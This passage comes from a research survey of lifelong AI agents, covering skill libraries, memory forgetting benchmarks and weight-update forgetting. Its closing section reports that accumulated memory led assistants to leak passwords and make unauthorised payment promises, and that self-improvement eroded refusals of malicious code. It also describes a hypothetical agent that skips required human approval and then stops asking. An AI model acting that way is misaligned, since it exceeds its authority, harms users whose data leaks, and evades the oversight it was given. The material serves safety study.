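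Skills can save a lot of computation. In SkillLearnBench, an agent with Self Feedback's skills used 390,000 tokens per attempt, against 727,000 without skills. Dividing by the pass rates gives roughly 1.3 million tokens per success with those skills, 0.8 million with human-written ones and 7.1 million with none. These figures leave out the tokens used to write the skills. If writing and testing a skill took a million tokens, an agent would have to use it about three times to save that many.

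Skills also take up little of the context. Li and colleagues found that a typical public SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long. GPT-5.3-Codex ended each ContinualSkillBench domain with about 41 skills. If each skill's name and description take 30 tokens, an index of them all plus one opened skill comes to about 2,400 tokens. In LifelongAgentBench, by contrast, a prompt with 16 replayed database tasks was about 18,000 tokens long.

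People can read and correct a skill more easily than a long transcript. An engineer who opened the 3D-scan skill could fix the claim about millimetres in a few seconds. The same mistake might appear in several places in a full transcript.

An agent can also use skills written by another agent, even one that runs on a different company's model. In SkillLearnBench, Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.7 percent of the time with skills written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.1 percent with its own. Good skills can make up for a weaker model. In SkillsBench, the small MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9 percent of its attempts with human-supplied skills, while GLM 5.1 passed 32.7 percent without them.

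Sharing also spreads bad skills, and some could contain malicious instructions. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills by April 2026, including duplicates between sources. They rated the public skills 6.2 out of 12 for quality on average, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence that skills help comes from agents that start with no memory and receive the right skill for the task, while an agent in use has to pick from whatever is installed. It is designed to compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic selection from a library, each with the agent's memory on and off.

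## What do agents forget when their weights never change?

An agent that records its experience in skills, summaries or notes can forget what it learned from that experience even though its weights stay fixed. It may drop a detail when it condenses its history, fail to find a fact among similar ones, or keep using a fact that is out of date. A newer lesson can also displace an older, better one.

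### Four ways to lose a fact

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) calls such losses "agent aging". Its benchmark, AgingBench, from the University of Texas at Austin, divides them into four mechanisms. Compression aging happens when the agent condenses its history and loses detail, so that a patient's exact dose becomes "a daily medication". In interference aging, the fact is still stored, but the agent confuses similar entries, such as John Smith and John Smyth. In revision aging, the agent keeps using an outdated fact, such as a premium plan the user has cancelled. Maintenance aging follows routine work on the memory, such as a clean-up that removes a recurring Tuesday appointment.

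The benchmark has seven scenarios, including a research assistant that reads papers, a lifestyle assistant that tracks budgets and allergies, and a coding agent. A program generates each history from a random seed and records which facts replace older ones and which are easy to confuse. In the basic setup, the harness condenses every session into a memory of limited length, and the agent starts the next session with only that memory. Zhu and colleagues tested 14 models in about 400 runs of 8 to 200 sessions.

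In the research scenario, when a prompt condensed the history loosely, eight models' recall of names and figures fell to half its starting level in 4.9 to 7.9 sessions, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. With a more careful prompt, recall never fell that far for GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B, though these runs lasted only 8 to 12 sessions. The small Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the careful prompt. Scoring relies on exact text, so an agent that remembered "about two thirds" instead of 66.3 percent would count as having forgotten.

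Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this kind of decay. The lifestyle assistants almost never broke a user's explicit rules, and they still discussed budgets sensibly after forgetting the amounts. But by the end, only 37 to 67 percent of their answers contained the specific amount, date or name the question was about.

Running totals were even harder. A user starts with $309 for dining and spends $87 and then $68, leaving $154, which appears nowhere in the conversation. An agent that missed the second expense would say $222, and every later answer would also be off by $68. With the loose prompt, the average error ranged from 64 for Qwen3-14B to 227 for GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents store such totals explicitly or recompute them periodically, since neither a larger model nor a better summary reliably helped.

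The maintenance results are less convincing. Clearing the history partway through changed the final recall score by between −0.50 and +0.21, depending on the model and prompt. The gain of 0.21 is more likely to reflect noise in short runs than a benefit from removing clutter.

### How one line fell out of a summary

A revised version of AgingBench compares ten memory systems on histories of 50 and 200 sessions. In one history, the user mentions their loyalty to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence in session 4 and never again. Other people's favourite brands appear in later sessions.

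One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rewrote its summary after every session. It was told to preserve every name, number and date, but the summary could be only about 2 percent as long as the history. After eight sessions, the line about the brand VelvetEssence was 40 percent of the way through the summary. By session 30 the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93 percent of the way through. The next five rewrites were all too long even after a second try, so the harness cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and by session 35 the line was gone. At session 45 the agent named a different brand, and at session 50 it said it didn't have the information.

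The agent had followed sound instructions for 30 sessions. The fact disappeared because it happened to be near the end of a text that was too long. On the Ibex project, the lost line could be the security architect's condition for approving the patched core, and the agent would continue as if no condition had been set.

A second agent, running GPT-4o-mini, kept notes that it could add, edit and delete. It first recorded VelvetEssence as the user's preferred store. From session 12 the correct note was still there, but the agent answered the question with MoonAura, a neighbour's favourite, because only that note now mentioned cosmetics. After session 24, the agent deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. It ended up confidently naming another rival brand, which is worse for the user than the first agent's admission that it didn't know.

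### Six agents, one wrong answer

Knowing that an agent forgot something doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Zhu and colleagues therefore test each question in three ways. The agent first answers with its own memory. They then give it a perfect search of that memory, and finally they give it the correct facts directly. The differences in accuracy split the total error into three parts:

search error = accuracy with perfect search − accuracy with own memory

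writing error = accuracy with correct facts − accuracy with perfect search

use error = 1 − accuracy with correct facts

Suppose an agent answers 50 percent of questions correctly on its own, 70 percent with perfect search of its memory, and 95 percent when given the correct facts. Then 20 points of its error come from search, 25 from what it stored, and 5 from failing to use the facts it was given.

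In one example, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. Fifty sessions in, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank when the user asked about their own app. Three of them, including a plain search over the raw conversation, had stored the right information and answered correctly when given perfect search. The search had found "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but not the sentence that said whose app "it" was. By then, the memories of the other three, including Mem0, held no link between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank, so better search would not help them without the original conversation.

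Clutter can also cause errors even when the model has the correct facts in its context. Agents given only those facts answered wrongly 2 or 3 percent of the time at session 50. When Zhu and colleagues added the same facts to the context each system had assembled, the error rate was still 2 percent for plain search but rose to 13 percent for the rewritten summary and 20 percent for Mem0.

Coding agents that manage their own files had a similar problem. Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source harness, worked on a small program over ten blocks of sessions. Their files preserved 77 to 85 percent of what they needed, but the agents recalled only 15 to 74 percent of it when asked. In the logs, the agents reopened their files but looked up more before correct answers than before wrong ones, so they apparently stopped searching too early when they got answers wrong.

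### Facts that keep changing

Some facts in the 200-session histories change many times. The table shows the percentage of questions about these facts that an agent running GPT-6 Luna answered correctly, grouped by how many versions each fact had gone through. The results for raw search come from 116 histories, and those for full context come from only 12.

| Versions | Raw search, latest | Raw search, one before | Raw search, how many | Full context, latest | Full context, one before | Full context, how many |
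|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 93 | 69 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 82 | 46 | 97 | 89 | 61 |
| 20 | 53 | 21 | 0 | 94 | 78 | 17 |
| 30 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 83 | 64 | 6 |

Both agents recalled unchanging facts at least 96 percent of the time, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. Raw search breaks down between 10 and 20 versions, probably because the versions look alike and the newest isn't necessarily the best match. The search in the bank example returned ten items, which would be too few to count 20 versions. The full-context agent had every version in its context and still usually failed to count them.

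An agent that keeps the complete record therefore avoids losing information to compression, but it can still fail when that information is revised. The complete record might even make revisions harder to handle, since every outdated version stays in the store and the agent could use it instead of the current one, like the old price column in Continual Learning Bench's database.

### When newer lessons displace better ones

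AgingBench mostly tests whether agents remember facts. PATH-Bench tests whether useful experience survives further experience by re-testing one probe task while an agent works through 100 others. Yang and colleagues drew 120 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench and WildToolBench. Each BigCodeBench task requires a single program, whereas WildToolBench tasks are four-turn conversations in which the agent chooses and calls tools. They removed tasks that strong models solved.

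The labels for helpful and harmful tasks come from trying each task as a worked example for every other, which gave 14,280 ordered pairs per benchmark. Three models ran each pair five times, or about 214,000 attempts per benchmark before any agent had started learning. Each model voted on whether the example helped, harmed or made no difference, and a pair got a label if at least two models agreed, as they did for 86 percent of coding pairs and 84 percent of tool pairs.

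Individual labels are noisy. On coding tasks, each model agreed with the majority on 75 to 77 percent of the labelled pairs. If three models voted at random among three equally likely options, each would still match the majority 71 percent of the time, because its own vote helps decide it. The labels are informative in bulk, though. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash between 3 and 12 coding examples labelled helpful at once, its score on the target task rose by 9 to 14 points, and examples labelled harmful lowered it by 10 to 16 points. They report this check only for coding.

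They then tested eight agents, all built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives forward transfer, then forgetting, both in points. A history is called helpful or harmful when 70 percent of its tasks have that label.

| Agent | What it keeps | Coding, helpful | Coding, harmful | Tools, helpful | Tools, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past transcripts | +0.7 / 11.5 | +5.1 / 18.1 | −1.5 / 4.9 | −3.1 / 4.6 |
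| HippoRAG-v2 | Linked passages | +4.6 / 5.3 | +7.0 / 16.2 | −2.6 / 3.9 | −0.5 / 3.7 |
| Clin | Causal rules | +3.2 / 10.1 | +7.0 / 16.2 | +0.7 / 2.6 | −0.6 / 2.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows | −4.7 / 8.5 | −8.4 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 2.7 | +2.0 / 1.8 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed guidance | +1.4 / 7.9 | +5.8 / 12.7 | +0.1 / 3.3 | −0.6 / 2.8 |
| MemRL | Cases weighted by reward | +0.8 / 9.0 | +5.4 / 10.6 | −3.4 / 5.7 | −5.3 / 4.6 |
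| AutoSkill | Skills | +6.7 / 7.0 | +6.7 / 7.9 | −5.1 / 4.7 | −3.9 / 4.0 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | −1.9 / 8.0 | −4.7 / 11.1 | −0.8 / 3.3 | −1.2 / 3.7 |

On coding tasks, harmful histories increased forgetting for every agent, raising the average from 8.4 points to 13.2. AutoSkill was the most stable, and BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves similar transcripts without filtering them, lost the most. On the tool tasks, average forgetting was slightly lower after harmful histories (3.4 points) than after helpful ones (3.9), so the labels apparently made little difference.

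Oddly, most agents also show more forward transfer on coding after harmful histories. The probes seem to explain this. Forward transfer is measured from the agent's first attempt at the probe, and forgetting from its second attempt, after five helpful tasks. Combining the published measures shows that BGE-M3 RAG's score rose between the two attempts by about 6 points in the sequences with helpful histories and 20 points in those with harmful ones, although every sequence began with the same kind of warm-up. The two sets of sequences probably used different probes, and agents facing harmful histories had larger gains to lose, which accounts for some of their extra forgetting.

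Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in a smaller experiment with matched probes. The agent attempts a coding probe, does five other tasks, tries the probe again, does five more, and tries it a third time. Five helpful tasks raised the scores of all eight agents. After five harmful ones, four agents got worse, including BGE-M3 RAG by 14.7 points, while Clin, MemRL, AutoSkill and SkillClaw still improved. Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed. At least over ten tasks, an agent's most recent tasks affected its score more than its whole history did.

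A memory method that worked well in one domain could work poorly in another. AutoSkill had the best average score on coding (73.9 percent after helpful histories, against 70.2 for the model without memory) but fell slightly below the memory-free model on tools. Clin did the reverse. MemRL was the only agent whose average beat the memory-free model's in all four conditions, but its forward transfer on tools was clearly negative, so doing well across a stream doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its gains on any particular task. These results come from one backbone and two domains, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

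### Does filtering stop the forgetting?

The proposed remedy is Selective Experience Use. Before each task, the agent retrieves experience as usual, and an extra model call compares the retrieved material with the task. The call can pass the material on unchanged, replace it with a short summary of the relevant parts, or discard it. This changes only what the agent sees for that task, not the stored memory.

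Adding this step to HippoRAG-v2, Agent Workflow Memory and AutoSkill reduced forgetting in all twelve combinations of agent, domain and history. The largest reductions were on coding after harmful histories, at 16.8 points for HippoRAG-v2 and 13.1 for Agent Workflow Memory.

These reductions are larger than the agents' total forgetting in the main experiment, which was 16.2 and 12.5 points. Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on only 20 of their 50 sequences, and the agents must have forgotten more than usual on those.

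A second problem is that Agent Workflow Memory forgot less after harmful histories mostly because it had gained less from the warm-up. Its forgetting fell by 13.1 points, but its forward transfer rose by only 1.7 and its backward transfer by 0.7, which implies that the rise between the first and second attempts at the probe shrank by about 12 points. In the helpful histories, by contrast, the same agent's forward transfer rose by 8.4 points, which looks like a real improvement.

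Forward transfer is the more reliable measure here because its baseline is an attempt made with no experience. It improved in ten of the twelve combinations, usually by less than four points. AutoSkill's average score on coding fell by 2.2 points after helpful histories and 3.3 after harmful ones. AutoSkill already selects which skills to load, so the second filter may have removed useful ones.

### Carrying experience between environments

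All of PATH-Bench's sequences stay within one kind of task. Qiu and colleagues tested the harder case of an agent learning in ten environments one after another, including simulated homes, online shops, airline bookings and web browsing. Transcripts from one environment can mislead an agent in another because the available actions differ.

LifeMem groups past transcripts by workflow instead of topic. A model reads each new transcript and either adds it to an existing group or starts a new one. LifeMem splits any group that becomes too large and varied, then writes one skill per group. For a new task, the agent gets similar transcripts from the same environment, along with the skills of the groups they belong to. Because a group can span environments, its skill can draw on other environments, but the transcripts the agent gets always use actions that exist in the current one.

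Qiu and colleagues compared LifeMem with Synapse (which retrieves transcripts), ExpeL (which distils general insights) and AutoSkill. The table shows each method's average final score and its backward transfer, which they report as a percentage change rather than in points.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, score | Backward transfer | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, score | Backward transfer | Qwen3-32B, score | Backward transfer |
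|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.8 | – | 41.1 | – | 34.0 | – |
| Synapse | 39.2 | −7.0 | 46.4 | −0.6 | 42.0 | −2.2 |
| ExpeL | 41.9 | +3.1 | 43.9 | −0.3 | 43.3 | −1.2 |
| AutoSkill | 33.2 | −8.5 | 40.6 | −9.1 | 35.8 | −6.2 |
| LifeMem | 44.1 | +5.7 | 48.0 | +3.1 | 46.5 | +6.7 |

LifeMem had the best score and backward transfer with every backbone. AutoSkill, the most stable agent on PATH-Bench's coding tasks, forgot the most here. Qiu and colleagues attribute the forgetting to distilling skills from one unsorted pool, where transcripts from unrelated environments add noise. That would explain why AutoSkill did well within a single domain, although the two studies also used different backbones and measured forgetting differently.

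Some individual results changed much more than the averages. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSkill's results on household and science tasks fell by 29 percent after it had learned the other environments. Small changes mean little, though. LifeMem's backward transfer of −1.8 percent on data analysis with GPT-4o-mini is a drop of one correct answer, from 56 to 55 out of 80. Memory also didn't always help. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 48 percent on web browsing without memory and 33 to 34 percent with each of the four methods, so preventing forgetting there would have preserved harmful memories.

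### What the remedies cost

Keeping the raw conversation and searching it is cheap because no model has to decide what to store. Zhu and colleagues report the model charges for running each memory system on 18 histories. With GPT-6 Luna, plain search cost $1.30, the rewritten summary $3.90, Mem0 $6.00, and A-Mem, which writes a note for every turn and revises related ones, $18.00. These are lower bounds because reused calls cost nothing. But plain search still has to find the right entry later, and it often fails when there are many similar entries or frequent changes.

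Giving the model the whole history avoids the search and held up much better when facts changed often, but the model has to reread everything for each question.

A developer could instead keep a summary for everyday use and the raw log beside it for checking. AgingBench tests only a partial version of this, which keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary. It cost $4.80, about a quarter more than the summary alone, and still failed the bank question, because by session 50 the conversation about PennyTrack had long since been folded into the summary. A complete log would have preserved the answer, but the agent would also need a way to detect that its summary was missing something.

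Selective Experience Use adds one model call per task, and that call has to read everything the agent retrieved. This adds little to a long coding job but could double the number of calls for a short question. LifeMem makes its extra calls when it stores experience, using one to assign each new transcript to a group and more to rewrite the group's description and skill. Neither approach recovers details already lost in a summary.

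Re-verification means checking a remembered fact before relying on it. Zhu and colleagues tried a limited version with Claude Code running Opus 4.7, forcing the agent to reread its notes before answering. This closed its gap in recall, but most of its failing code tests still failed because they came from poor work during writing. Rereading also can't catch a note that has become false since the agent wrote it. Catching that requires checking the outside world again. In the database stream of Continual Learning Bench, checking that a remembered column is still current would use one of 15 queries and lower the score for a correct answer by about 0.07 points, while answering with an outdated price loses the whole point. Checking everything would waste most of the benefit of remembering, so the agent has to judge which remembered facts are likely to have changed.

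## What changes when the weights are updated too?

The agents in the main benchmarks can lose their notes, but they can't get worse at arithmetic or Python, because their weights never change. Continual Learning Bench allows any combination of model and learning mechanism, including weight updates, but as of late November 2026 none of the twelve agents on the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain updated its weights. They list this as a limitation of their study and hope that other researchers will contribute such methods. Among the earlier benchmarks, StuLife is an exception, because its designers also tried training a small model on its own successes.

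Part of the reason is practical. Asawa and colleagues ran commercial models through their developers' interfaces, which don't give outsiders the weights. Researchers who study weight updates therefore tend to use small open models, and Continual Learning Bench is too hard for those. A small model might fail nearly every database question both before and after training, so researchers would learn little about the training method.

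### How an update can damage an unrelated ability

Training starts from an error, such as the low probability that a model gave to the correct next word. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient, g. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

θ′ = θ − η × g(new)

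Here η is the step size. The same step also changes the model's error on everything else it can do. For an old ability with gradient g(old), the change in error is approximately

change in old error ≈ −η × g(old) · g(new)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, learning the new material makes the old ability worse.

A model with two weights might have an error gradient of (3, 1) on a new task and (−2, 0.1) on an old one. The dot product of these gradients is −6 + 0.1 = −5.9, so one training step on the new task, with a step size of 0.01, raises the old error by 0.059 and lowers the new error by 0.10. If the step changes only the second weight, which barely affects the old task, the old error falls by 0.001, but the new error falls by only 0.01, a tenth as much as before.

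Gradient Episodic Memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed along with their transfer measures, stores examples of old tasks and adjusts any weight update that would raise the error on them. That works when a network has learned 20 known tasks, but nobody has a complete list of a general language model's abilities to draw examples from.

### Forgetting after new facts and new skills

The closest tests of weight updates measure whether a model can learn facts or single skills without losing others. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the weights that old abilities rarely use. Their model has a memory layer with about a million slots, and each word activates only a few of them. The method updates only the slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses.

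"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" taught a model new facts and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated general knowledge questions. For the same amount of new knowledge, the model's score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training of all the weights, 71 percent with low-rank adaptation, and 11 percent with sparse updates. These are relative drops, so a model that started at 0.30 would end at about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.27. The poor result for low-rank adaptation matters most in practice because it is the usual way to adapt a model with limited compute. The sparse method needs a model with a memory layer, which most released models don't have.

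In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026), one copy of the model sees a worked example in its context and acts as the teacher. A second copy answers without the example, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the second copy trains on text that it wrote itself, its behaviour changes less than it would if it copied an expert's text. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this gave better results on new tasks and much less forgetting than ordinary training, and that one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. On the Ibex project, the teacher could have the note about the missing signal in its context while the second copy learned to write suitable patches without it.

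In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out some implications, trains on them, and then answers questions without the passage in its context. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers. Accuracy rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent. Training on the raw passage gave only 33.5 percent, so an agent that trained on its unedited Ibex transcripts might also learn very little. As the model trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones declined, so better training material didn't prevent forgetting.

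Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge such methods by how well a model predicts text, whether it absorbs inserted knowledge, or how accurate it is on a new task with separate training and test sets. These tests don't require an agent to choose its actions, interpret an unclear failure and decide what was worth learning.

### Training an agent on its own failures

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) trains an agent on its own mistakes. Its method, Self-Direction, updates the weights of the backbone model, Qwen3.6-27B, after failures. On the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, the success rate rose from 38.8 to 55.8 percent, a net gain of 28 tasks, or 17 points (95 percent interval 11.2 to 22.8). Full-context learning wasn't an option because the full records of the failures, with the agent's reflections on them, would have been more than ten times too long for the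 model's context.

The agent's failures appear to have come from the same tasks it was later tested on, and if so, that gain doesn't measure transfer. An agent can also pass a task on a second attempt by luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* therefore reports both the share of tasks solved in at least one of several runs and the share solved in all of them. An agent that solves a task half the time has an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success in three runs, but only a 12.5 percent chance of three successes. Learning should raise the share of tasks solved in every run, which retrying alone can't do.

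### Agents that only ever trained on a clean slate

Even when a lifelong agent's weights stay frozen in use, their earlier training affects how the agent handles persistent state. Standard reinforcement learning resets the environment after every attempt, so an agent trained this way has never had to deal with leftover files, an old conversation or its own mistakes from the previous job.

In *No Reset*, a late 2026 paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Romain Froger and colleagues tested agents on sequences of tasks. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they built the sequences from GAIA2, a successor to GAIA, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable when their history, memory, files and earlier actions carried over from one task to the next.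 Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences, a method they call sequential reinforcement learning, so that the agents could learn how an early action constrains later ones. This made the agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not been trained on.

Voss gives no scores for these results, so the report supports their direction but not their size. The claimed transfer is the most interesting part because it would mean that the agents learned to work in a cluttered environment, not just to do particular tasks. Showing that the sequences caused the improvement would require a control agent trained with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

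There may also be a remedy in the harness that takes fewer resources. Voss cites Anthropic figures in which clearing stale context improved performance by 29 percent over a long session, and adding a memory tool raised the total improvement to 39 percent. An editor's note marks the figures as unverified.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), a study of smaller models, suggests why resets could produce this weakness. It replaces an agent's task with another and checks whether the agent keeps taking actions that suited the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B do this more in all three test environments. The model also paid less attention to the words of the task and more to its latest observation. If the task never changes during training, an agent can often do well by reacting to what it sees and ignoring the instructions. Adding altered tasks to training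 reduced the problem and raised success in unfamiliar situations by 12.7 points in a simulated household, 4.4 in science experiments and 4.1 in online shopping.

In robotics, *CRONOS* (2026) trains robot controllers with either a long or a short stretch between resets of the scene, then has them do four tasks in a row. Controllers from both kinds of training did about equally well on the first task. On the second, the controller OpenVLA succeeded 40 percent of the time after training with the long stretch and 26 percent after the short one. By the fourth task, the longer training had nearly doubled its success rate. The pattern was similar for sequences that the robots hadn't practised. This is only indirect support for the result on language-model agents, because a robot arm has to deal with displaced objects rather than a long and confusing conversation.

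Resets aren't always possible during training anyway. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, fully restoring a phone takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen between attempts. Changed files and clipboard contents remain, and nobody can restore outside state such as social media posts. The researchers still reset the phones fully from time to time, because leftover results can make a task trivial, as when an agent is asked to add a contact that its last attempt already added.

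### Does persistence itself cause the failures?

Several tests without weight updates are consistent with the finding that sessions are harder when they carry over. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects with linked subtasks spread over 70 web applications. The best agent fully completed 38.5 percent of the subtasks, and none completed a project. Under identical scoring, agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a project than on the same subtasks in isolation. Some of this drop probably comes from the links between subtasks, since an early budget error can make a later booking fail even if the agent handles its history perfectly.

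*LongDS-Bench* (2026) covers long data-analysis sessions and resets some agents partway through. The reset helped on tasks where agents had done badly with their state kept, and hurt on tasks where they had done well. A clean start may remove a bad state and waste a good one, but some of the pattern could also be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by accuracy in the persistent run and then compared that same run with the reset one. If an agent's true accuracy is 50 percent either way and its persistent run scored 20 percent through bad luck, the reset run would probably score higher, and the reset would seem to have helped. Agents also took fewer steps per request as sessions went on, an average drop of 4.3, which left less checking to catch early errors.

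In Continual AutoResearch, agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* recommends keeping state when time or computing is limited, but warns that one wrong assumption or fragile piece of code left in a workspace can affect several later tasks. The effect of a persistent session therefore seems to depend on what it contains, and training on sequences would be most useful if it taught agents to recognise a bad state.

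### A fair test against notes and skills

A comparison of weight updates and notes would test four versions of an agent on the same open model and task stream: neither method, notes only, weight updates only, and both. The stateless baseline should use the original weights, because wiping an agent's notes before each task doesn't undo changes to its weights. Suppose the original agent scores 0.40, the agent with only weight updates scores 0.55, and the agent with both scores 0.60. The gain from experience is 0.20 measured against the original agent, but would appear to be only 0.05 if the baseline kept the updated weights.

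Every version should also get the same amount of experience. In StuLife, Qwen3-8B attempted each task eight times to produce training material, which is far more practice than an agent with a memory system gets from working through the term once. One test could give each method the same saved transcripts and feedback. A second should let each agent gather its own experience, since an agent that learns faster may also produce better material to learn from. In both tests, an agent should train only on tasks it has already finished, just as a note-taking agent learns only from past tasks.

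Training is a large one-time cost, while replayed history adds a cost to every model call. In LifelongAgentBench, replaying 16 database tasks added roughly 17,000 tokens to a prompt. If a training run cost as much as reading 20 million tokens, replay would reach that cost after about 1,200 such prompts, or more if the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

*SCLATE* (2026) could support part of such an accounting because it handles both memory systems and training. In a simulation of 30 workdays, it recorded every model call and attributed it to the agent or to the memory system. The memory systems' calls made up a median of 4.2 percent of all tokens. Counting those calls alone would miss the larger number of tokens the agent used to read what the memory returned. But the platform's training experiment uses 293 separate software tasks and tests on SWE-bench Verified, so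 it doesn't show how training compares with notes on the same stream of tasks.

The last requirement is to test old abilities outside the stream, both before and after it, as Lin and colleagues did with NaturalQuestions. For an Ibex agent, that could mean Python, arithmetic, general knowledge and refusals of harmful requests. Agents with notes should take the same tests with their notes available, because irrelevant material can lower their scores too. Small losses are hard to detect, but they can add up. If a model starts at 70 percent, it takes about 4,200 questions for a two-point drop to be twice the standard error, assuming independent runs. Losing half a point per update would lower the score by ten points after 20 updates. A developer could restore the weights saved before the damage, but would also lose whatever the model had learned since then.

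## Can accumulated experience make an agent less safe?

Training an agent on its own work can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, just as it can weaken its Python skills. An agent with frozen weights can also come to behave worse, because its stored experience changes the model's input. Researchers call this drift, a word they also use for two other problems.

One of these is falling success, which is mostly what AgingBench measures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which memories that a model repeatedly condensed helped the agent at first but eventually made it perform worse than an agent with no memory. The other is concept drift, in which the environment changes and a memory becomes false. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this with tasks such as booking a room, where an up-to-date calendar shows the correct room and a stored memory may give a different one.

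Behavioural drift is a change in an agent's conduct. For example, the Ibex agent might commit three patches without the security architect's approval and, when nothing goes wrong, stop asking for it. An agent that lost the approval rule from its summary would also stop asking, but because it forgot the rule. A success score might not reflect either failure, and could even rise, since skipping approval saves time.

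### Testing conduct along a stream

Counting an agent's violations over time doesn't show whether experience caused them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the 20 months to August 2001, when Enron was close to collapse. Violations accumulated as the emails became more sensitive, but this also happened with an agent that had no memory.

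They therefore saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 probes, so that only the memory changed. The agent could not store anything from the test. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if a judge model found the answer unsafe, the agent's model gave a safe answer without memory, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved memory. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 91 percent of 855 cases.

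The main tests used office assistants at a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar, each with about 4,000 harmless interactions. The share of probes with a memory-induced violation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for memory designs that search broadly through old material, but stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for a short-term memory that favours recent items. Most of the upward trends persisted when the history was shuffled, so the amount stored mattered more than its order, although one tree-structured memory did much better after a full shuffle.

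These rates don't show how often an assistant would misbehave in use, because the researchers chose probes on which at least one memory design had already failed. A random set of probes gave the same upward trend at lower rates. The rise with a longer history is more informative than the comparison with the memory-free agent, which can't leak a patient's record it has never seen.

Some of these violations are more like factual errors than changes in conduct. One assistant used an old postal code even though the email thread contained the correction. In another case, a summary merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the assistant relied on it to promise a third employee £20,000 without authorisation.

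A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, harnesses for agents that can access a user's files and shell. One of the agent's own notes described a workflow, such as a server health check, that could expose passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations to the agent's memory, asked it to run the workflow, and searched its answers, files and tool logs for the passwords. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and harness tested, and none of the agents pointed out the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase and Haiku 4.5 the largest. In a small sample of 20 probes per harness, GPT-5.4 with the most memory exposed passwords twice in OpenClaw and six times in SecLaw.

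The unsafe note was the same throughout, so the added text must have made the agent more likely to follow it carelessly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the safety instructions, and that routine talk about configurations makes handling passwords seem normal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the added text was about software development. Adding the same amount of text about cooking would help distinguish them. If that had the same effect, the cause would be the longer context rather than anything the agent learned.

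### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself have harmful results, even without an attacker. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls it uses for a task). The table shows their main before-and-after results in percent. SEAgent and SE-Agent are unrelated systems, despite their similar names.

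| Route | System and model | What the test counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Refusals to write malicious code | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 |
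| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 |

Absolute-Zero makes up its own coding tasks and trains on solving them. Besides losing refusals, its four models gave a smaller share of safe answers to about 21,000 harmful questions, a drop of 6 to 9 points. The share fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. This looks like the forgetting that other weight updates cause, with safety among the abilities lost. These models had weak safeguards to begin with, so the result is less informative about a commercial model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

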